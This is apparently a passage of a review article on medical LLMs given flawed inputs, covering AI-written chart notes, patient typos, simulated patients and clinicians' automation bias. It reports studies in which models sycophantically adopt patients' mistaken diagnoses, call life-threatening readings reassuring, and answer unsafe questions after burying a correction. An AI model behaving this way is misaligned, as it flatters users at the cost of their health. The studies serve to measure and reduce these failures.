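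Copied text and boilerplate had little effect on the final summaries, but AI-written notes made them slightly worse. When inserted text made up a quarter of the record, AI-written notes reduced similarity to the clinician's own summary by 0.66 percentage points more than copied notes did for the main model, and by 0.66 to 1.13 points more across all seven models tested. When inserted text made up half the record, another LLM rated the summaries' accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI-written notes than with random snippets of human text. The summaries also grew longer and included more claims absent from the clinician's summary, although the share of claims that contradicted it barely changed.

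The damage came from the content of the AI-written summaries, not from their style. When the LLM rewrote the copied notes in its own words but kept their content, the resulting summaries were almost the same as those made from the copied notes. A summary includes some problems and omits others, and the next model reads that selection as one more note in the chart. Qwen3.8-27B was no better at reading its own notes than Gemma was at reading Qwen's.

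The effect is modest, about half the difference between two runs of the same model on the same record. Overlap with a clinician's summary is also an imperfect measure of truth, because a true and useful statement that the clinician left out counts as unsupported. The experiment doesn't prove that AI-written notes fill charts with false statements. An LLM wrote the inserted notes under instructions to state nothing that the chart didn't contain, and Liu and colleagues did not test the scribes that hospitals use.

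The models in both experiments include some of the newest in this literature, such as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which NVIDIA presented in October 2026. The rules for MIMIC data required the researchers to run everything on their own computers, so they used only models that anyone can download, not the larger commercial models that hospitals connect to their records.

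## Experiments with typos, missing facts and mistaken patients

Patients misspell words ("headahce"), leave out symptoms, contradict themselves and arrive with a diagnosis they found online. Experiments that plant false statements in written cases leave out most of these problems, because the planted statements are usually well-formed sentences. Other groups have tested how LLMs handle messages closer to the ones patients send, though several of these tests used software to simulate the patient.

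### Typos, capital letters and strong language

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style and typing of patients' messages while trying to keep the medical content the same. They used 61 invented cancer patients, each with a short record and a question for the clinic, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. A small LLM changed the gender and tone, and simple text rules made the other changes. The researchers left the cancer patients' medication lists unchanged.

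Four models answered each message in its original form and in nine altered forms: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The researchers then extracted the answers to three questions from each reply:

- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come in to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department?
- Does the patient need a medical resource such as a laboratory test, a scan or a referral?

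An LLM can give different advice when it reads the same message twice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore measured how often the advice changed between repeated runs on the original message, and subtracted that from how often it changed when the message was altered. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice switched to staying at home |
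|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Patient's gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Typos changed the self-care advice about 7 percentage points more often than chance alone would. Only 1 of those points came from switches to advising patients to stay at home, and that result was not statistically significant, so most of the extra changes were apparently towards more care. The effect was smaller on the other two questions, at 3.1 points for whether the patient should come in and 0.9 for tests and referrals. In the part of the material where clinicians had supplied the right answer, typos raised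 the rate of wrongly telling patients to stay at home by 1.8 points, compared with 5.9 points for colourful language.

The typos were not very realistic. A program inserted or replaced letters at random in 3% of positions, producing phrases like "pastV feWw days", whereas people swap neighbouring letters, spell by ear or let their phone substitute a real word. Some of the other changes may carry clinical meaning. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" has given a weaker report than one who writes "I've developed a rash", and a careful reasoner should give it slightly less weight. Part of the shift for uncertain language may therefore be reasonable, but this reasoning doesn't apply to capitals or typos.

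The same group tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases from licensing exams and dermatology. Typos lowered accuracy by about 7 points, whether the model read a written case or questioned an AI patient. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, so all these figures describe models of that period.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether clinicians' advice would shift too. It put the same three questions about 800 case texts to four models and 36 medical students, with three students reading each text. The study kept the changes of gender and tone, dropped the typos, and added two new formats, an AI doctor's interview with an AI patient about the case and an LLM's summary of that interview.

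They concluded that gender and tone influenced the models more than the students, but their measure makes this hard to judge. They used mutual information, which is higher when the answer to the original text better predicts the answer to the altered text. The models almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended tests. A model that always answers "no" has a mutual information of zero, even though its advice never changes. This must explain some of the gap between models and students.

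The result for AI-written text is clearer and points in the opposite direction. After reading an LLM's summary instead of the original case, the students recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often, while the models' average advice hardly changed. One explanation MedPerturb offers is that the AI-written versions hid or dropped relevant details. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some of the differences on individual cases are disagreements between students, though this should affect the averages less.

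### Patients who press a wrong diagnosis

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or wants to hear, whether or not it is correct. It probably comes partly from training, because developers often reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and people like answers that agree with them.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured the effect of patients' mistaken beliefs using 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with one right and three wrong answers. For every question, GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answer that a patient could most plausibly believe. The same model then played two versions of the patient. The neutral patient gave a full and accurate account. The mistaken patient held to the wrong answer throughout and stressed whatever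 fitted it, but still included the facts that pointed to other answers. The model under test picked an answer after three rounds of conversation.

| Model | Neutral patient | Mistaken patient | Mistaken patient, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
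| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |

Accuracy fell by between 7 and 39 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo ended at 25%, the score expected from random guessing, but its errors were not random. In 81% of its wrong answers it chose the patient's diagnosis, so it agreed with the mistaken patient in about 61% of all consultations. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest share of wrong answers that matched the patient's diagnosis, at 46.7%. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one-third expected if errors were random. That benchmark is too low because the patient always held the most tempting wrong answer, which a model working alone would also have picked more often than the others.

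Telling the models about the problem helped little. A prompt to identify the patient's possible bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points, and a prompt to separate objective from subjective information made four of the six models worse. The most consistent gains, 2.5 to 5.5 points, came from a prompt to consider all relevant medical aspects before answering. Lowering the temperature did not help, and it lowered the smallest Gemini model's accuracy by another 13 points.

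The last column of the table shows the remedy that worked best. The first model still talks to the patient, but o1-mini, a model built for longer reasoning, reads the transcript and gives the diagnosis. Every model except GPT-4o gained 10 to 39 points, and Zuo and colleagues calculate that this recovered about 90% to 140% of the points those five models had lost when the patient was mistaken.

A recovery of 140% probably reflects more than resistance to patients' mistakes, because o1-mini is a better diagnostician than most of these models and raised their scores with the neutral patient too. A fairer test of resistance is to compare o1-mini's accuracy on transcripts from neutral and mistaken patients. Its accuracy was 5.5 to 14.8 points lower with the mistaken patients. On GPT-4o's transcripts it lost 12.4 points, more than the 8.5 that GPT-4o lost on its own. When o1-mini did the interview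 itself, it lost only 2.1 points (87.2% to 85.1%).

So most of the damage to the second model's judgement came from the transcript. Zuo and colleagues suspect that weaker interviewers reinforce the patient's story during the interview. The second model would then read the same mistaken idea from two speakers, much as a doctor might read one report repeated in three notes. This is probably a concern for hospitals that use a cheap chatbot to take the history and a stronger model to reason about it.

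The simulated patient was an extreme case because it never wavered and used phrases like "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve", which few patients would. The models are also old. The experiment tests a narrow kind of error. The patient was wrong only about what the facts meant, so a model that ignored the patient's opinion still had all the information it needed.

### Contradictions and impossible readings

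Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, started from existing medical conversations in English and Chinese, some real and some role-played, and found 692 in which the patient did something that makes a safe answer harder. They sorted these into four behaviours and defined what counts as a failure for each:

- Contradiction (91 conversations). The patient makes two statements that can't both be true, and the model uses them without resolving the conflict.
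- Factual inaccuracy (65). The patient states a false medical claim, such as that vaccines cause autism, and the model accepts it.
- Self-diagnosis (275). The patient proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and the model adopts it without checking.
- Refusal of care (261). The patient rejects or questions the recommended care, and the model gives in.

Eleven models each wrote the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, and human reviewers confirmed or rejected them. The reviewers confirmed 189 failures, including 68 by Llama 3.1 8B, 10 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2 by GPT-5. These counts are minimums because the reviewers did not check everything that GPT-4o had passed.

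Contradictions caused 100 of the 189 failures. Their failure rate was 10% across the 11 models, compared with 1.3% for the other three behaviours together. Usually the model accepted one of the two statements and continued. In one conversation, a parent says that the baby has had a little millet porridge but also that they haven't added any foods. Perhaps the parent doesn't think of thin porridge as food. A doctor would ask about the contradiction, because the answer matters if the baby has diarrhoea.

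When Li and colleagues had a simulated patient continue each of the 189 conversations, the model corrected its mistake in only four.

They then inserted contradictions about symptoms into real conversations about children. When the parent first denied a symptom and then reported it, models that failed to ask about the conflict mostly assumed the child was ill (175 of 247 failures), which at least errs towards caution. When the parent first reported the symptom and then denied it, models ignored the conflict in 88 of 250 failures and assumed the child was well in another 63.

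The other stress test used abnormal numbers. It was based on a real exchange in which a patient with diabetes said of his blood sugar, "i think it's been under control it's eight hundred so". Somebody has to question a reading of 800 mg/dL, because the patient is either in serious danger or has misread the meter or misremembered the number. Li and colleagues put 50 abnormal values into conversations in which the patient thought all was well. Of these values, 23 were risky, 22 life-threatening and 5 clinically impossible.

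Llama 3.3 70B failed to challenge 35 of the 50 values, and in 28 of those cases it told the patient that the value was normal or reassuring. GPT-4 missed 31 and GPT-4o-mini 30, including all five impossible values. Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 9, none of them impossible, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 2. The test does not measure how models handle wrong numbers that look normal.

Li and colleagues also tried four prompts intended to reduce failures. The most effective one named the four failures and told the model to avoid them, but in 352 ordinary conversations it also made models correct patients who had said nothing wrong. DeepSeek-chat's failures fell from 10 to 2 while its needless corrections rose from 0 to 58. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures fell from 14 to 5 and its needless corrections rose from 0 to 23, while GPT-5's failures fell from 3 to 1 and its needless corrections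 rose from 1 to 6. GPT-4o did this scoring without human checks, and about 78% of its labels had been right when people reviewed them earlier. Most clinic conversations contain no contradiction, so with DeepSeek-chat this prompt would produce far more needless corrections than useful ones. Asking models to reason step by step often increased failures, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 16 to 40.

### Corrections followed by an answer to the mistaken question

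A model can point out a patient's error and still do harm. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that rest on a mistake, where a good doctor answers a different question from the one the patient asked, which the paper calls redirection. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how best to remove a splinter. She should have the toe examined rather than be told how to remove the splinter herself, because foot infections are dangerous in people with diabetes.

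The researchers used GPT-5 to search 33,090 Reddit questions answered by verified clinicians for cases where the clinician addressed a different question from the patient's. It found 1,103, about one in thirty. A physician checked 300 of them and found only seven that did not belong. The researchers then gave 100 of the questions to five models and scored each reply separately on whether it corrected a false assumption and whether it still provided what the patient had asked for.

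| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Answered the mistaken question anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

The two scores add up to far more than 100% for most models, which means many replies did both. At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 replies did. In the splinter case, it warned the woman not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, which she had said it was, and then explained how to remove it. Physicians read ten of the GPT-5 replies that contained a correction. In three, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the physicians described such corrections as "drowned out" by the rest.

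Better detection alone would not fix this. When Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, nearly every reply mentioned one, but GPT-5 still answered 60% of the mistaken questions and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 33%. The researchers blame the usual idea of helpfulness, in which a good reply answers the question asked.

GPT-5 failed only 2 of 692 times in Li and colleagues' test but did badly on MedRedFlag. Part of the reason is that MedRedFlag contains only questions that a clinician had declined to answer as asked. Its scoring is also stricter. A reply that flags the error and then helps anyway would probably pass Li and colleagues' test, which measures whether the model accepted the false claim. Which standard is right depends on what patients do with a long reply, and neither study measured that. MedRedFlag also doesn't test how often models redirect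 patients whose questions were sensible, so a model could score well by challenging every patient.

The clinicians' answers on Reddit are also a proxy for the truth. A doctor reading a forum post can't examine the toe, and the patient's unlikely assumption will sometimes be correct.

### What people leave out

In all of these tests, the text contained evidence of the mistake, such as two statements that contradict each other. An omission leaves no such evidence. If a patient writes about a very bad headache but leaves out that it came on suddenly, every sentence in the message is true, and it describes an ordinary bad headache. To catch the omission, a model would have to know that sudden onset can mean bleeding around the brain, and choose to ask about it from among the hundreds of other things the patient hasn't mentioned, most of which don't matter.

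Measuring how much people leave out when they consult a chatbot requires real participants. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each with details of the illness, the person's life and their medical history. One described a 20-year-old student with a sudden severe headache. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

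When the models were given the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

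Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where information was lost. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, so some information was lost before the model answered. The rest was lost afterward, because participants often left the right condition out of their final answer even when the model had mentioned it. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

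To see what had gone wrong with the information participants gave the models, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other nine. The sample was small, and the researchers made these judgements themselves.

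The participants had less reason to leave things out than real patients do. They had just read the facts in a written scenario, so they didn't have to recall years of medical history, and the illness wasn't theirs to be embarrassed about. They still left things out, presumably because they didn't know which details mattered. One participant withheld information on purpose to test whether the model's suggestions were right. Others asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which steered the model towards a single explanation. Real patients might, however, describe their pain more fully than participants who were only imagining it.

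Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care, which was correct, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected the data in autumn 2024 and expect newer models to score higher on medical knowledge, but they are unsure whether that would help users. Such models would still have to ask for any symptoms the user left out.

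### AI that asks the questions

Recent work from Microsoft shows that software can be very good at asking for the information it needs. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on 22 October, of MAI-DxO, a system that directs an LLM to act as a panel of physicians. The panel proposes diagnoses and chooses which questions and tests to try next. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The comparison somewhat favors the software because hospitals would normally send the hardest of these cases to specialists, but the margin is large.

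The system starts with very little information, whereas models in most benchmarks receive a complete case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same benchmark, describes turning 304 published cases into step-by-step encounters. The AI or physician reads a short summary and then has to request every further detail from a "gatekeeper", another model that reveals findings only when explicitly asked. The score also includes the cost of visits and tests, which discourages ordering everything.

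This directly tests the skill that was missing from the conversations in Bean and colleagues' study. A diagnostician that asks well can fill gaps that a patient would never have filled unprompted. Unlike a patient, though, the gatekeeper works from a published case. The paper's abstract describes it as withholding findings until asked, and doesn't mention answers that are mistaken, half-remembered or untrue. On that description, every gap in the case closes as soon as somebody asks the right question. The 83% therefore measures how well the system finds out what it doesn't know, not how it would cope if one of the answers were wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned.

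The other simulated patients in these experiments have the same advantage over real ones, because the language model playing the patient has the case file in its prompt. Gourabathina and colleagues instructed the AI patient in their diagnosis test to use only the information in the case and not to invent symptoms. Even the stubborn patient in Zuo and colleagues' study was wrong only about the diagnosis. If the man with the head injury were a simulated patient with apixaban in his file, he would mention it when asked about blood thinners. The real man might have forgotten the name, or think of it as "the clot tablets", and answer "no".

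Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients behave like people by repeating their experiment with an LLM in place of each participant, for 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. They were also oddly uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did. Across scenarios, the simulated users' success was only weakly related to people's success in choosing an action, and unrelated to it in naming conditions. A developer who used this simulation to decide which kinds of case were safe would have learned almost nothing about how the product's real users would do.

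Researchers could easily instruct a simulated patient to forget the name of its blood thinner, but they would need studies of real patients to decide how often it should forget, which drugs, and whether a second question should help it remember.

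## Trials of clinicians who are given wrong AI advice

A wrong answer from a model harms a patient only when somebody acts on it, and hospitals rely on clinicians to read it critically first. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, points out that this assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Several research groups have tested this assumption by showing clinicians wrong advice and recording how many follow it.

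### Automation bias in the cockpit and the clinic

Automation bias takes two forms, commission errors and omission errors, according to a definition by Mosier and colleagues quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. A commission error means following a wrong instruction, as when a doctor skips a necessary scan because the software advised against it. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a doctor assumes a patient's drugs are safe together because a medication checker gave no warning.

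The idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, notes that autopilots did not end crashes, partly because crews became complacent. It quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. *Check the box!* describes flight simulator experiments in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when the researchers had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system.

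In the systematic review *Automation bias* (2011, in print 2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt applied this research to health care. They found that decision support usually improved performance overall, but that studies often overlooked the new errors it introduced. The software they reviewed was much simpler than an LLM, but clinicians already deferred to it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

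Omission errors are harder to notice because nothing prompts the clinician to think again. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article, describes a study in which readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) overlooked abnormalities that the computer had failed to mark. When an image was ambiguous, they took the lack of a mark as reassurance.

People sometimes follow a machine even after noticing that it conflicts with another source. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who fetched a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet. The medication record called for Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but the cabinet's screen showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse saw the discrepancy but trusted the screen. By the next morning the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

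### Mammograms with false suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

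| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests. Very experienced readers still misclassified more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

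Nobody read the images without an AI suggestion, so the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% doesn't show how much the AI worsened radiologists' performance. The 12 images may have been harder than the rest, which could explain some of the 60-point fall but probably not all of it. The system was also wrong in 30% of the test images. In real screening, AI support can clearly help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, in which cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 with AI.

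*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* compared each general practitioner's answers about skin lesions before and after the doctor saw what they believed was an AI's opinion. When the opinion was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points on the same cases, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the decline.

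### Doctors trained to question ChatGPT

Training doctors in how LLMs fail might help them resist wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training that included writing prompts and critically evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources if they wished. For 22 of the doctors the recommendations were unmodified, while for the other 22 the researchers had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

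Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Under the trial plan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed them, the top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

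Those averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. The doctors were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

The training can't have been enough, but the trial doesn't show whether it helped, because every participant had it. Every participant also had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether doctors given flawed advice scored lower because the advice misled them or only because they missed the help that the other group received.

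The same researchers then tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of scores from three LLMs from different families.

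The doctors with the signal scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a worthwhile gain for something so inexpensive, though the interval includes effects too small to matter. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could account for most of the gain. The result doesn't show that the signal recovers half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, because the two trials had different models, doctors and comparison groups.

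### Mistakes that nobody planted

Planted errors might be easier or harder to spot than those an AI makes by itself. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) let the errors arise naturally. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM, based on 40 difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened, displayed possible diagnoses and suggested what to ask and examine. It heard only the conversation and had no access to the case file.

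The doctors included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 75% of the assisted consultations and 65% of the unassisted ones. After adjustment the gain was 12.3 points. The doctors were not allowed to look anything up in either condition, so the comparison is with a doctor who has no help. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors, to show how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI without being influenced by it. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 47 of those consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 (40.4%). When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, they matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%).

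Without the background run, all 29 matches would have looked like automation bias. The adjusted difference between the conditions was 17 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the study is too small to rule out no effect. The doctor and the AI were often wrong together even when neither could influence the other. Both were working from the same conversation, and a hard case that points to the wrong disease can mislead both.

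The assistant seemed to help more on harder cases. Assistance added 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered performance by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how badly the unassisted doctors did in the same study, which exaggerates this pattern. A case that those doctors failed through bad luck counts as hard, and the assisted doctors will tend to do better on it even if the assistant doesn't help.

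Other trials found little sign of harm. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI support had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for those without and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Clinicians rarely switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion, so they lost more accuracy by disregarding good advice than by accepting bad advice.

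*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot with real patients before their appointments. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted its content, and could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests that doctors did not copy the chatbot's content wholesale, but it is weak evidence about errors. A patient who forgets to tell the chatbot about a drug may well forget to tell the doctor too, and then the notes in both groups will lack it.

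Sánchez, who reviewed the mammography experiment and the first Lahore trial, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the effect, but there is stronger evidence that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, since it has misled radiologists, GPs and hospital doctors in separate experiments.

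### Whether explanations help

Clinicians might notice when a program's reasons are bad if they could see them, which is partly why US regulators have encouraged makers to show the logic of their software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants used the history, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure.

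Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap that coloured the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

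The accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, and the difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant. Some heatmaps gave clinicians reason to doubt the biased model because they highlighted low bone density, a sign of age that is unrelated to pneumonia, yet clinicians still accepted the diagnosis. Heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced a model, but clinicians have to work out what that implies.

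This trial had a baseline without AI, so it can separate the harm done by bad predictions from the lost benefit of good ones, which the Lahore trial could not do. Without heatmaps, results with good and bad predictions were 14.2 points apart. Of those points, 11.3 were harm compared with having no AI, and the other 2.9 were lost benefit. A similar split may apply to the doctors in Lahore, but their task was different and nobody has measured it.

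LLMs can explain their answers in words, which might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three formats, with its natural mistakes uncorrected.

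| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

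The ranges in the last column separate cases in which the accompanying explanation was correct from those in which it was also wrong. The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. A list with a short justification for each disease may look as though someone has already considered the alternatives.

Radiologists did best with the step-by-step format, but GPT-4 was also most accurate in that format, so some of the gain came from better answers. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the advantage was no longer significant. The figures for wrong diagnoses rest on four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats. They also don't show how many radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided; in the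 Madrid study, a large share did. Showing radiologists written reasoning did not clearly make them better at rejecting wrong answers than showing them only a diagnosis.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. LLM explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect. This resembles the anchoring that a triage note can cause. Forming a judgement first does not always prevent deference, since the GPs who judged skin lesions did so and still gave up correct diagnoses.

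### Errors in the advice and errors in the input

In the trials that planted errors, the advice was wrong but the case information was accurate. The record of the first Lahore trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies that the planted errors "should be identifiable by trained doctors". This is a fair way to measure automation bias, because doctors can only be blamed for following bad advice if they could have known better. A careful participant could reread the case, see that the advice didn't fit it, and score full marks.

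The man with the head injury presents the opposite problem, because the assistant's advice fits a summary that is wrong but that the doctor believes. The same actions are therefore not equally useful in the two situations.

| Check | Wrong advice about a true case | Sound reasoning from a false case |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case again | Can expose the error | Appears to confirm the advice |
| Reading the AI's explanation | Can reveal a bad step | Shows valid steps from a false starting point |
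| Asking a second model with the same text | Can produce a disagreement | Will usually produce agreement |
| Asking the patient a new question or calling the pharmacy | Seldom needed | Can expose the error |

The traffic light from the second Lahore trial shows the limits of the third check. Its three models come from different families, so they probably make partly different mistakes about medicine, and averaging their ratings makes sense when the case information is correct. If each independently caught 80% of some kind of bad advice, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if all three are given a record that lists the man's blood pressure tablet and statin but not apixaban, their agreement adds no evidence about his medicines. The light would probably be green. If doctors look less closely at advice with a green light, the signal that helped them in the trial could make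 them less likely to ask about blood thinners.

An explanation might still help if it stated which patient facts the advice depended on. If the assistant wrote "no scan needed, provided he takes no blood thinner", the doctor could ask the man whether he takes one. None of these trials tested explanations of that kind.

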